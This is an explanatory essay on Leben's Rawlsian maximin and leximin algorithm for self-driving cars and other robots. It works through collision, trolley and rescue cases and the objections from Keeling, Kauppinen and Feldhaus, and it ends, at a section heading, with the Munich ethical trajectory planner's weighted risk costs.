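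Leben also specifies whose interests the algorithm counts and which facts about them it may use. He includes anything with its own preferences, including animals, but ranks animals in a lower tier, so their losses matter only when no human stands to lose a primary good. A robot may use physical facts that affect a person's prospects, such as age, size and whether the person is inside a car, but not race, religion, occupation or sexual orientation. He therefore objects to Moral Machine, an online game from MIT that asked players to choose between victims described as executives, criminals or homeless people.

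Payoffs for life and health can come from accident records. If 1 in 100 people of similar age and size survived one kind of impact and 95 in 100 survived another, the payoffs are 0.01 and 0.95. Opportunity is harder to measure. Leben suggests taking a large sample of ordinary activities, such as holding a job or owning a home, and checking how often people with a given disadvantage appear in it. If blind people made up 0.01% of the population but 0.001% of the sample, they would take part at a tenth of the expected rate. He calls the method crude and notes that it cannot separate the effects of blindness from the effects of discrimination against blind people.

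People also disagree about how much liberty a given amount of safety is worth, and Leben finds no correct exchange rate. He therefore applies maximin within a single life: if the robot doesn't know which good a person values more, it should avoid the largest loss in any of them. This allows a robot to injure someone slightly to free her from a kidnapper. But the robot can't tell which loss is largest without putting injury and captivity on one scale, which requires the exchange rate Leben said was missing.

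### The collision case

In the car case from *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, the payoffs are chances of survival. *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2017), a summary of the article, works through the case with one passenger and four pedestrians, all of whom begin with a 0.99 chance of survival.

| Action | Passenger | Each pedestrian | Lowest payoff | Expected survivors |
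|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| Swerve into wall | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.97 |

Maximin requires braking because it raises the lowest chance of survival from 0.01 to 0.05, even though it reduces the expected number of survivors (the sum of the chances in each row) from 3.97 to 1.19. Measuring losses from 0.99 gives the same answer, since the largest loss is 0.94 with braking and 0.98 otherwise. The answer would also be the same if forty pedestrians each had a 0.05 chance of survival.

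Swapping the two low numbers gives a pedestrian whom the car hits a 0.01 chance of survival and a passenger who hits the wall a 0.05 chance. Under maximin, the car now swerves. The expected survivors are 1.03 for braking and 4.01 for swerving, almost the same as before, so a car that maximised expected survivors would swerve in both cases. Keeling rejects Leben's answer to such cases in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017).

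To produce such numbers in traffic, Leben proposes an "h-value", a risk of harm between 0 and 1 for each person on each path the car could take. It depends on the relative speed and angle of the impact, the person's age and size, and whether the person is walking, cycling or in a vehicle. Leben accounts for the likelihood of a collision separately. Hitting a car with three occupants yields four h-values, one for each of them and one for the robot car's passenger. If a path carries a risk of 10 on a scale of 100 for the passenger and 80 for a cyclist, a utilitarian car scores it at 90, a maximin car at 80 and a purely selfish car at 10. Each car then selects the path with the lowest score.

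In ordinary driving, all of them would steer for open space and stop. Leben expects differences to appear only over millions of small adjustments. He predicts that a utilitarian car would have fewer collisions in total, while a maximin car might have fewer fatal ones, and he proposes a large simulation to test this. The collision case gives some reason to doubt the prediction about fatal collisions if one counts deaths, because braking there leads to 3.81 expected deaths and swerving to 1.03.

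### Two ways to break a tie

When maximin leaves several actions tied, Leben's version of leximin deletes one copy of the tied payoff from each of their profiles and applies maximin to what is left. It repeats this until one action wins, and if no payoffs remain, it chooses at random. His earlier rule, Maximin+, differs only in deleting every copy of the tied payoff at once. This difference determines which action the algorithm selects in the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Leben gives death a payoff of -99.

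| Action | The one | The five |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | -99, -99, -99, -99, -99 |
| Divert the trolley | -99 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Doing nothing gives five people a payoff of -99, and diverting gives one person -99. Everyone else gets 0, so both actions have the same lowest payoff. Leximin deletes one -99 from each profile. Doing nothing still has four left, while diverting has only zeros, so leximin selects diverting, which kills one person. Maximin+ deletes every -99 from both profiles. Only zeros remain, so it deletes those too and chooses at random between one death and five.

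Leben defended Maximin+ in his earlier work and still thinks Rawls would have preferred it, but he gave it up because of a much smaller example with the profiles (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2). The first is better for the second person and the same for the others. Maximin+ deletes every 1, which leaves (2, 2) and (2), then deletes every 2 and ends up indifferent. Leximin deletes only one 1 from each profile, compares (2, 2) with (1, 2), and chooses the first. Leben says he missed the problem because he had been thinking mostly about distributions between two people.

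Besides being indifferent between profiles, Maximin+ can pick the worse one. If the last person's payoff is 3 instead, the profiles are (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1, 3). After Maximin+ deletes the 1s, it compares 2, 3 with 3 alone and picks the second profile, which is worse for one person and better for nobody. Leximin cannot make this mistake. If one profile is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, then once both are sorted from lowest to highest, it is at least as high at every place and higher somewhere. Leximin decides by the first difference, so it picks that profile.

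With this change, the number of people affected matters again in a theory whose thick veil had hidden it. Leben defends this by saying that equal suffering is worse when more people undergo it, whoever you might turn out to be. But the numbers count only in a tie. If the five on the track would each lose 98 and the one would lose 99, leximin still favors letting the trolley run on. Estimated survival chances will rarely be exactly equal, so a car using leximin would nearly always do what it would do under plain maximin, including in the collision case. A designer could make ties more common by rounding. If the car treated 0.05 and 0.01 as both roughly zero, it would swerve and save the four, but its decision would then depend on how coarsely the designer chose to round.

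### When a person disagrees with her payoffs

A robot shop assistant that applied standard payoffs without exception would refuse to sell cigarettes, because smoking lowers the customer's chance of survival. Leben avoids this by treating the payoffs as defaults. The robot assumes that everyone values the primary goods equally and above everything else, until a person tells it otherwise. If a customer says that she prefers smoking to long-term health, the engine uses her ranking instead.

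If there is time to ask, the robot confirms the person's preference, checks that nobody is forcing her, looks for general impairments such as intoxication or being a child, and tests whether she knows enough about the matter. The checks get stricter as the possible loss grows. A customer buying cigarettes might have to answer a true-or-false question about lung disease, while someone who wanted a spider tattooed across her whole face would have to wait and take a course on how often people have tattoos removed. A car about to crash has no time for these checks, so it uses the defaults.

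Medical robots usually do have time, and Leben would have them obey a refusal. He discusses Mary Northern, a 72-year-old woman in Tennessee who had gangrene in both feet and refused amputation. She was lucid about most things but seemed to deny that she had the disease. Suppose her chance of survival was 0.9 with the operation and 0.1 without it (these numbers are invented). The default payoffs favour operating, but nobody else is affected, so once she ranks keeping her feet first, the robot must not operate. Leben accepts this result. If she could not respond and no ambulance could arrive in time, the robot might operate.

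This is hard to reconcile with the sliding scale. A refusal that will probably kill the patient should require the strictest test of competence, yet for medical robots Leben sets almost the weakest one possible, that the patient is conscious and able to make an explicit request. He argues that doctors, psychiatrists and judges already struggle to tell who is competent, and that a machine should err on the side of consent. That worry about machines is reasonable, but it is also a reason to have the robot call a human, which Leben forbids in Northern's case if she has said she doesn't want an ambulance.

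Consent also works less well when other people are involved. A passenger may tell her car that she would rather take a risk than arrive late. This gives the car the order of her preferences, but maximin also requires comparing her payoff with a pedestrian's. That comparison requires a survival chance equivalent to arriving late, and Leben's procedure confirms only rankings.

### Looking several steps ahead

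Leben thinks a robot should apply leximin to the whole path, not just to where it ends, because he holds that goods spread over time are no different from goods spread over people. A chess program evaluates a line of play by its final position and will give up a queen on the way to checkmate, and Leben thinks a robot should not treat people as the program treats its pieces. For each possible path, the robot records the lowest payoff that anyone receives at each step, then compares the resulting lists. Leben's example has three people and six possible paths.

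| Path | Lowest payoff at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Lowest on the path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 9, -13 | -13 |
| 2 | 4, 9, -1 | -1 |
| 3 | 4, 7, 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5, -33, 8 | -33 |
| 5 | 5, -33, 15 | -33 |
| 6 | 5, -8, -1 | -8 |

Maximin selects Path 3, since nobody on it ever falls below 4. (The book's text names Path 2, giving its lowest value as 4, but Path 2 drops to -1.) A chess program would take Path 5 to reach the 15 at the end. A robot that looked only one step ahead would also choose badly. It would prefer the first move on Paths 4 to 6, which gives the three people 5, 10 and 12 instead of the 4, 7 and 8 on the other paths, but every continuation from there leads to serious losses.

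The rule is strict even when the same person bears the loss and gets the later benefit. Leben says it rejects exposing the worst-off person to terrible harms for her own long-run good. It can still approve life-saving surgery, because a path with -20 now and +50 later beats one that reaches -99. But consider a knee operation that would bring -20 and then +50, when living with the bad knee would bring -5 and then -5. Leximin over paths ranks the operation lower because -20 is worse than -5, yet many patients would choose it without hesitation. Patients could overrule the algorithm by consenting to the operation, unless they were unconscious.

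### Rescue and security robots

For rescue robots, Leben shows that one rule can reproduce several policies that hospitals and emergency services already use. The payoffs are again changes, this time in the chance of survival, measured in percentage points.

| Case | Robot helps the first person | Robot helps the other or others | Leximin's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One against one, equal losses | 0; -99 | -99; 0 | Random |
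| One against two, equal losses | 0; -99, -99 | -99; 0, 0 | The two |
| One sick, two healthy who can wait | 0; -50, -50 | -80; 0, 0 | The sick person |
| One sick, two healthy who cannot wait | 0; -99, -99 | -30; 0, 0 | The healthy pair |

In Leben's view, the third case covers most epidemics and rescues, because healthy people usually lose less by waiting. In the last case everyone left behind will die, and the sick person loses only 30 because that is all she had. Leben sees the same switch at Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, where the staff evacuated the sickest patients first, then reversed the order as conditions worsened. People still dispute whether the emergency was that extreme.

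Leben accepts that the engine would let any number of sick people die to save one healthy person, if the healthy person has more to lose than each of them. This follows from measuring changes, not from maximin itself. Suppose ten patients each have a 30% chance of living, one has a 99% chance, and whoever the robot leaves behind dies. Measured by changes, the worst loss is 99 if the robot leaves the healthy patient and 30 if it leaves the ten, so it saves the one. Measured by final levels, the lowest payoff is 0 either way. The next lowest is 30 if the robot helps the ten and 0 if it helps the one, so leximin saves the ten.

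Leben applies the same arithmetic to a police robot that comes upon a violent robbery. If the robot does nothing, the victim loses 70 and the attacker loses nothing. The attacker loses 10 if restrained and 99 if killed, and either action protects the victim completely. Under leximin, the robot restrains him. It would do so however much the attacker stood to gain from the crime, whereas a robot that added up payoffs might let a sufficiently profitable robbery go ahead. The robot acts only to stop a present threat to someone's primary goods, and leaves punishment to the courts.

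The rule gives odd results when the robot cannot restrain anyone. If its only options are to kill the attacker or do nothing, it does nothing, since -70 is better than -99. If the attacker is about to kill his victim, each action leaves one person at -99 and the other at 0, so under leximin the robot chooses at random. If there are two murderers and one victim, the robot lets the victim die. The payoffs do not record who started the fight, which most people would think matters a great deal.

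For military robots, Leben derives the familiar principles of capturing enemy soldiers when possible and minimizing civilian deaths. He suspects that fully autonomous weapons are too dangerous to build and would rather put the engine in systems that a human controls, for example as a safety catch that prevents firing on unarmed people. He adds in a note that a strike that kills civilians must save more people than it kills, and that enemy deaths count toward the number killed, which he calls "a strange quirk of Leximin". By this count, a robot that could protect ten villagers only by killing the fifteen men sent to massacre them would have to let the villagers die.

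## Objections to maximin in collisions, with the replies

Leben treats the villagers' case as an acceptable quirk. Critics of his collision algorithm think some of its results are bad enough to count against maximin itself.

### Many lives against a few points

In the collision case, maximin has the car brake because a 0.05 chance of survival for each pedestrian is better than a 0.01 chance for the passenger. The objection about numbers has three premises:

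1. Whenever the lowest payoffs differ, maximin decides by them alone, however small the difference.
2. Estimated chances of survival nearly always differ.
3. A very small difference in one person's chances should not outweigh many other people's lives.

The first premise follows from the definition of maximin. Leximin's tie-break hardly weakens it, because exact ties have probability zero if estimates can take any value between 0 and 1 and vary smoothly from case to case. Rounding helps a little: if the lowest payoffs of two actions were independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, rounding down to hundredths would produce a tie in 1% of cases, and rounding down to tenths in 10%. But a difference of 0.002 could still decide who lives, since rounding down to tenths would turn 0.099 and 0.101 into 0 and 0.1.

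A designer could avoid fixed boundaries by treating any two payoffs within 0.05 of each other as tied. That can make the ranking circular, as in this invented case with two people.

| Manoeuvre | Lowest payoff | Other payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.20 |

A and B tie on the lowest payoff, and A beats B because its other payoff is higher. B beats C in the same way. But C beats A on the lowest payoff alone, because their lowest payoffs differ by 0.08, which is too much to count as a tie.

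*Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) reaches a similar result about the worst-off as a group. If rankings must not go in circles, several plausible definitions of the group lead back to something close to leximin, though a fixed threshold lets the number of people count. Suppose the group includes everyone with less than a 0.10 chance of survival, and the car minimises their total shortfall from 0.10. Braking leaves four people 0.05 short, a total of 0.20, while swerving leaves one person 0.09 short, so the car swerves. If it compared the group's average chances instead, 0.05 for braking and 0.01 for swerving, it would brake, as under maximin.

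The best reply to the objection denies the third premise. No one suffers the sum of several people's losses, so perhaps a car should compare people's claims one at a time. Leben similarly argues that adding up payoffs lets the happiness of many outweigh the suffering of one. Kauppinen gives an example that lends this some support in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* A driver must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or set off a rock slide that will destroy a thousand empty parked cars. Kauppinen thinks the driver should set off the rock slide.

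The example supports limiting which harms are added up, but it doesn't support refusing to add them up at all. Kauppinen's own principle, adapted from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, is to minimise the sum of expected harms, leaving out any that are too slight to count against the gravest claim at stake. This leaves out the damage to the parked cars but includes the harm to the pedestrians, since each one's chance of survival would fall by 0.94, compared with 0.98 for the passenger. Because all four people count, the car swerves. One can therefore protect the cyclist's arm without accepting maximin.

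Keeling also makes this objection with pedestrians who would be injured instead of killed. In Feldhaus's (2026) reconstruction of the case, in *On Rawlsian Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, a car must either let its passenger die or inflict debilitating, lifelong injuries on pedestrians. Leben's algorithm saves the passenger however many pedestrians would be injured. Leben replies that such cases are highly improbable, and that he would always rather be an injured pedestrian than the dead passenger. Feldhaus answers that not everyone shares this preference, since some people choose assisted death over severe suffering. Even if everyone did share it, it would only settle a choice between one death and one such injury, so it wouldn't show that one death is worse than twenty such injuries.

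The appeal to improbability is awkward for Leben, who elsewhere explains why rare cases matter. American drivers covered about 3 trillion miles in 2014 and had around 30,000 fatal crashes, so Leben estimates that cars ten times safer would still have about 3,000 a year. Few of those would be dilemmas, but as Keeling argued, what matters in a simplified case probably matters in ordinary traffic too.

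Leben's more general reply is that every moral rule has counterintuitive results if people follow it consistently. Philosophical Disquisitions describes this reply as probably the more important one. Utilitarianism, for example, has such a result in the case of the surgeon and the five patients. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects maximin merely for having some odd results, but it gives no reason to prefer maximin to a rival whose odd results are milder or less frequent. Leben also counts agreement with everyday intuitions in favour of his theory, but Feldhaus points out that he never explains which intuitions are evidence and which need correcting.

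### A chance of survival is a gamble

The parties in Rawls's original position choose how society will distribute primary goods. Leben counts life as a primary good, but his payoffs in collisions are probabilities of survival, and Keeling doubts that a probability of survival is a primary good. Someone with a 0.05 chance of survival will either live or die. In Keeling's view, the people in Leben's original position are therefore choosing between gambles rather than distributions of primary goods.

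If so, the usual standards for rational gambling apply to them. Keeling relies on one from expected utility theory, the Archimedean property, which is closely related to the continuity axiom. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C. Then for some probability ε, above zero but perhaps tiny, she would rather have A with probability 1 − ε and C with probability ε than have B for certain.

In an invented case, a car with one passenger and nobody else nearby can make one of two manoeuvres. The first will certainly paralyse her but cannot kill her. The second has a one-in-a-million chance of killing her and otherwise leaves her unhurt. If payoffs are chances of survival, the first scores 1 and the second 0.999999, so maximin selects the manoeuvre that paralyses her. This fits an objection that Feldhaus attributes to Keeling, that Leben's algorithm can select outcomes to which a passenger could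 not rationally consent.

However much she values staying alive, she will accept a small enough risk of death to avoid paralysis, unless she doesn't mind paralysis at all. If escaping unhurt has a utility of 1, death 0 and paralysis v, then a gamble that kills her with probability ε and otherwise leaves her unhurt has an expected utility of 1 − ε. She prefers it to certain paralysis whenever ε is less than 1 − v. If v is 0.4, she accepts any risk of death below 60%, and if v is 0.999, any risk below 0.1%. Leben's remark that he would always choose injury over death doesn't answer the objection, because the Archimedean property already assumes that she prefers paralysis to death.

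A natural repair is to include injuries in the payoffs. Leben already proposes a single scale of injury with death at one end, and uses survival as a stand-in for it. If each person's payoff were her expected utility on that scale, the car would take the one-in-a-million risk, and maximin would apply only between people. This answers the case of the lone passenger but raises a problem for the wider theory. If a person may accept a small risk of death to avoid a likely lesser harm, it is unclear why she may not accept a small risk of being the worst-off person behind the veil. This is close to Harsanyi's objection. Leben can answer that behind his thick veil she knows nothing about her chance of occupying any position. That reply is consistent but rather contrived, because she would still know the exact chance of survival in every position.

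Keeling also notes that leximin would require saving the greater number in such cases if the car knew who would survive. Each payoff would then be 1 or 0, the lowest payoffs would usually tie, and the tie-break would favour the action with fewer deaths. On the estimates in the collision case, there is a more than 90% chance that braking would kill more people than swerving. A defender can fairly reply that the car must act on what it knows, and that a person's claim to protection depends on the risk she faces at the time. Still, the car could predict as it braked that braking would almost certainly be wrong by leximin once the outcomes were known.

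### When precautions count against people

Maximin favours whoever would be hurt worst, so being fragile can be an advantage. Jesse Kirkpatrick complained in Slate that a car choosing between two motorcyclists would hit the one wearing a helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive. Leben discusses this as an objection to both utilitarian and maximin cars, since either would make that choice.

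Maximin also has a version of the problem that utilitarianism avoids. Suppose the passenger in the collision case buys a car with a stronger frame, which raises her chance of surviving the wall from 0.01 to 0.06. The lowest payoff for swerving is now above the pedestrians' 0.05 if the car brakes, so the car swerves. With the weaker frame it would have braked, so the safer car has cut her chance of survival from 0.99 to 0.06. A car that maximised expected survivors would swerve in both cases, so the stronger frame would help her.

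Leben splits the objection into a practical worry and a moral one. The practical worry is that people will stop taking precautions, which he calls "just silly". Seat belts occasionally kill people too, and everyone still has good reason to wear one. The survival figures support him. The stronger frame lowers the passenger's chance of survival by 0.93 in the dilemma and raises it by 0.05 in an ordinary crash into a wall, so it is worth having if such crashes are at least 19 times as common as the dilemma, as they surely are.

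The moral objection is that it is unfair to burden people for being careful. Leben replies that words like "punish" and "target" suggest an intention to harm that the algorithm doesn't have. He adds that if leximin is the best procedure from the original position, its choice is fair by definition. Neither reply is convincing. The rider with the helmet can still complain that he bears the risk because he took care, even if the algorithm had no intention to harm him. The second reply depends on leximin being the best procedure, which the critic disputes.

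It would be better to change the payoffs by having the car ignore helmets and assign every rider an average chance of survival, much as Leben already has it ignore religion and occupation. Suppose the rider with the helmet would survive a collision with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. The car would use 0.5 for both and choose at random, and the expected number of deaths would rise from 0.4 to 0.5. Some people would accept that increase to avoid penalising riders who take care, but a utilitarian would not.

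Who counts as fragile also depends on what the payoffs measure. Leben gives an example in which one person has a 0.5 chance of survival and 30 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health) left, while another has a 0.8 chance and 5 such years. The first is worse off on survival alone, but multiplying the two figures gives 15 and 4, which makes the second worse off. Leben thinks people behind the veil might accept this weighting, but he worries that it comes close to ranking lives by their social value. Philosophical Disquisitions adds that the car would need everyone's health score in advance, and that the surveillance needed to collect the scores would bring its own social harms.

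### Who created the danger

Kauppinen uses two cases to argue that it matters what people did to bring about the danger they face, which their chances of survival don't reflect. In the first, three students racing each other home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver cannot stop in time and can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where a man, Sven, is walking back to work. In the second, three marathon runners follow a misleading sign off the course and jump over a barrier in front of a car, reasonably believing that the road is closed. The driver's only alternative is to steer towards another man, Ned. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to steer towards Sven but right to steer towards Ned.

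Leximin cannot distinguish these cases. If everyone who might be hit would have a 0.3 chance of survival, the lowest payoffs tie, and the tie-break sends both vehicles onto the footpath. A utilitarian would also send them there, so the objection applies to any rule that considers only outcomes.

Kauppinen explains the difference by liability. A person is liable to a harm if she has lost her right against it through something she did, which need not mean that she deserves it or is to blame. In an unavoidable accident, he holds, people are liable if they are at least minimally responsible for creating the situation. That takes three things:

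- They were in a position to know that their action created a non-negligible risk of such a situation.
- They could have done something else without unreasonable cost.
- They acted voluntarily.

The lost runners do not meet the first condition, and the students would not have met the second if they had been fleeing a terrorist attack. Kauppinen holds that anyone who can shift a risk from people who are not liable to people who are should normally do so, because it is unfair for the harm from one person's risk-taking to fall on someone who took no part in it.

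Kauppinen applies the same reasoning to passengers. Jerry keeps his self-driving car in good order, but freak circumstances send it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit her or take Jerry into a ravine. Jerry chose to use a machine he knew carried some risk, so Kauppinen concludes that the car should by default put more of the risk on him. Leben quotes a Mercedes-Benz manager who told Car and Driver the opposite in 2016: "Save the one in the car".

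The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that a user whose car crashes has done nothing that other users don't do, and is just unlucky. Kauppinen replies that this clears Jerry of blame but doesn't make it fair for Janey to bear the harm. Since Jerry is only slightly liable, ideally the two would share the harm. Because a death can't be shared, the car could instead choose its direction by a weighted lottery.

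In the original collision case, Kauppinen's default would make the car swerve, contrary to maximin, unless the pedestrians were themselves liable. In Philosophical Disquisitions, they stumble into the road from behind a parked car. The payoffs would be the same whether they were drunk, very young, or running from an attacker.

Leben's most promising reply is that a car cannot tell who has been reckless. Kauppinen, writing in about 2018, largely agrees. He thinks people are fairly good at judging this, but that vehicles of that time and the near future could not pick up the subtle cues quickly enough. AI systems now recognise far more in a street scene, but it is still hard for them to work out, in the instant before a crash, what a stranger had reason to believe. While that remains hard, a designer has some excuse for leaving responsibility out of the payoffs.

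Kauppinen instead takes the same difficulty as a reason to restrict self-driving vehicles where they mix with people, a reason to be weighed against the lives the vehicles would save. His default about passengers requires no mind-reading, because a programmer can set it in advance.

A contractarian could instead build responsibility into the principles. Kauppinen outlines how to do this using T. M. Scanlon's view that an act is permissible if it falls under a principle nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, someone who could easily have avoided creating the danger has a weaker complaint about bearing it than a bystander does. But the resulting principle would take priority over maximin, so a contractarian who gives this reply accepts that maximin needs correcting.

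### Fair choices that add up badly

Rawls meant his principle for society's basic institutions, and a principle good enough for a whole society need not be good enough for each decision within it, as the following invented case shows. Cars twice have to distribute risk between the same two people, and the payoffs are their chances of surviving each encounter.

| Choice | Mia | Omar |
|---|---|---|
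| First encounter, equal option | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| First encounter, unequal option | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Second encounter, equal option | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Second encounter, unequal option | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Surviving both, equal options | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Surviving both, unequal options | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Maximin favors the equal option each time because its lowest chance of survival is 0.90, compared with 0.89 for the unequal option. Mia and Omar each end up with a 0.81 chance of surviving both encounters, whereas two unequal choices would have given each of them 0.88. The rule therefore leaves both of them worse off, even though it is meant to protect whoever is worst off.

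Leximin makes the same choices because there are no ties to break. Leben's method for looking several steps ahead doesn't help either, because 0.90 followed by 0.90 beats 0.89 followed by 0.89. To avoid the problem, a designer would have to combine each person's chances across the whole series before comparing people.

Maximin is not the only principle with this problem. Paseau and Saunders (2015), in *Fairness and Aggregation*, show that distributions which are each fair on their own can be unfair together, and they illustrate this for two leading theories of fairness. Maximising a sum avoids the problem, at least when payoffs add up and one choice doesn't affect the next, because the highest total each time gives the highest total overall. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), which is about the fairness of algorithms more generally,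 likewise argues that applying Rawls's principle locally is not enough to make a society fair.

A defender of maximin can reply that the example fits collisions poorly, because the same two people will seldom meet in two emergencies, and someone who dies in the first cannot be better off in the second. This reply is reasonable for any particular pair of people. But people change places in traffic, since most passengers are pedestrians at other times, and a manufacturer has to choose one policy for millions of cars.

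One could therefore apply maximin to policies, comparing how the worst-off person would fare under each policy over many years. Someone who occupied each of the five positions in the collision case equally often would have an average survival chance of 0.24 if cars braked and 0.79 if they swerved. Someone who always rode in cars would do better if cars braked. The answer depends on how people travel, which a designer could find out. This choice is also much closer to the kind Rawls had in mind.

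### Leben's reading of Rawls

Keeling and Feldhaus think that Leben uses the veil of ignorance in the wrong place. In Rawls's four stages, people choose principles of justice behind the veil, then a constitution, then laws, and they learn more about their society at each step. In the last stage, judges, officials and citizens apply the rules to particular cases with full access to the facts. A car's decision in a collision belongs to this last stage. Feldhaus concludes that Leben confuses choosing principles with applying them, and that he should have used some version of the difference principle instead of the maximin rule.

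Even the difference principle may not be what Leben needs. According to *Who are the least advantaged?*, Rawls meant it to give priority to the total or average benefits of a least advantaged group, which includes more people than the very worst off, and did not intend it as leximin. But Feldhaus goes too far in saying that Leben's tie-break has no place in Rawls's theory, since Rawls discussed a lexical version of the principle.

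These objections would matter less if Leben had a good enough independent argument for maximin. Keeling says Leben needs one because his algorithm cannot be defended in Rawls's terms, though Keeling adds that he and Leben agree more than they disagree. Leben's independent argument is that maximin best solves problems of cooperation. Feldhaus objects that even if morality began as a solution to those problems, it may have developed other purposes since. That seems right, and it adds to the difficulty that collisions offer no mutual gains. Feldhaus is less fair in suggesting that the approach leaves out animals and people who cannot cooperate, since Leben includes both by asking what any creature with preferences would agree to if it were rational.

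Other parts of Rawls's work may suit cars better than maximin. Brändle and Schmidt approach automated driving through public reason, the idea that citizens should justify shared rules to one another on grounds they can all accept. Feldhaus, who still thinks Rawlsian algorithms are promising, recommends reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their principles and their considered judgements until the two fit together. If people still judged, after reflection, that a car should let one passenger die to spare many pedestrians lifelong injuries, the designer would change the principle. The designer could do this before installing the rule, so the car would still follow a fixed rule that people can inspect, though probably no longer pure maximin.

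## Maximin as one cost among several in motion planning

Most engineers who build maximin into a car's software don't use it alone. They weigh the prospects of the worst-off person against other considerations, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a loss to that person. The most developed planner of this kind comes from the Technical University of Munich (TUM). *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) combines maximin with three other principles for distributing risk. Geisslinger extended this work in a doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), and Leben was one of the examiners.

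### How the planner scores a trajectory

A trajectory is a path together with the speed at each point along it. The Munich planner looks two seconds ahead and plans again every tenth of a second, each time in four steps:

1. It generates many candidate trajectories and estimates the risk that each one imposes on every road user it has detected.
2. It sorts them by validity, checking whether the car can physically drive them, whether they lead to a collision and whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk.
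3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the best available class.
4. It drives the one with the lowest cost.

Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, R = p × H. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will be and how uncertain each position is. Harm represents the chance of a serious injury, from 0 to 1. The planner estimates it from each party's change in speed in the collision, using a curve fitted to American crash records. That change depends on mass, so if a 1,500 kg car hits a 100 kg cyclist, the cyclist undergoes about 94% of the total change in speed. A separate, steeper curve applies to people without a vehicle around them. The model leaves out age and sex, whereas Leben would let a robot consider age and size.

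If at least one trajectory stays below the maximum acceptable risk, the planner weighs risk against comfort and progress. Otherwise, it considers only risk. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, a car with no risk limit overtook a slow scooter despite oncoming trucks. With a limit of one in ten million, the same car stayed behind the scooter.

### Four costs and their weights

For a trajectory that affects n road users, with risks R₁ to Rₙ and harms H₁ to Hₙ, the planner calculates four terms:

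- The Bayes term is the average risk: J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ)/n.
- The equality term is the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over all pairs: J_E = Σ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (n(n − 1)/2).
- The maximin term is the greatest possible harm to anyone, raised to a power γ of at least 1: J_M = (max Hᵢ)^γ.
- The responsibility term adds up the risks of people who helped to create the danger, each multiplied by a degree of responsibility rᵢ between 0 and 1: J_R = r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ.

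In the dissertation's version, the weights combine them as follows:

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B/n) J_R

Despite its minus sign, the last term never rewards the car for endangering a reckless cyclist. The first and last terms together equal (w_B/n) times the sum of (1 − rᵢ)Rᵢ, and rᵢ is always below 1, so a responsible person's risk only counts for less in the average. The planner treats someone as responsible if the collision would happen outside the area that person could legally reach, for example after crossing a red light. The factor rᵢ quantifies Kauppinen's idea of liability, though nobody has settled what its values should be. Geisslinger and colleagues accept Kauppinen's point that a car cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one running for his life.

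Unlike Leben's maximin, the maximin term ignores how probable a collision is. It therefore depends on the worst result across both people and circumstances, and Harsanyi's objection about the flight to Chicago applies to it directly. In an example from Geisslinger, two people are certain to suffer harms of 0.6 and 0.5 under one option, while under the other each has a 50% chance of a harm of 1. The maximin term favours the certain injuries, although their average risk is higher, at 0.55 against 0.50. The equality term does worse still in another example, where it favours certain and maximal harm to two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them. Geisslinger takes such cases as a reason to mix the principles.

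### When the weight changes the choice

In an invented case, a car can pass close to a cyclist or pull out towards an oncoming van. Nobody is responsible for the danger, and γ is 1. The first three columns of numbers give the probability, the harm, and their product, the risk.

| Trajectory | Passenger | Cyclist | Van driver | J_B | J_E | J_M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.060 | 0.9 |
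| Pull out | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.120 | 0.133 | 0.5 |

If the maximin weight is 0.1 and the Bayes and equality weights are 0.45 each, passing close to the cyclist has a cost of 0.132 and pulling out has a cost of 0.164, so the car passes close. If the maximin weight is 0.3 and the other two are 0.35 each, the costs are 0.303 and 0.239, so the car pulls out. The choice changes when the maximin weight reaches one sixth.

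These collision probabilities are far higher than those of ordinary driving. If they were all a thousand times smaller, the risks would shrink but the harms would not, and a maximin weight of just 0.0002 would be enough to send the car towards the van. That is why the planner needs to raise harms to the power γ, which makes them smaller because they are below 1. Geisslinger picked a γ that brings the average maximin cost into roughly the same range as the other costs, so the exponent affects maximin's influence on the car at least as much as the weight does.

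The term's use of harm instead of risk also matters a lot. If it used the highest risk to any one person, passing close would score 0.09 and pulling out 0.20, so even pure maximin would have the car pass close to the cyclist.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

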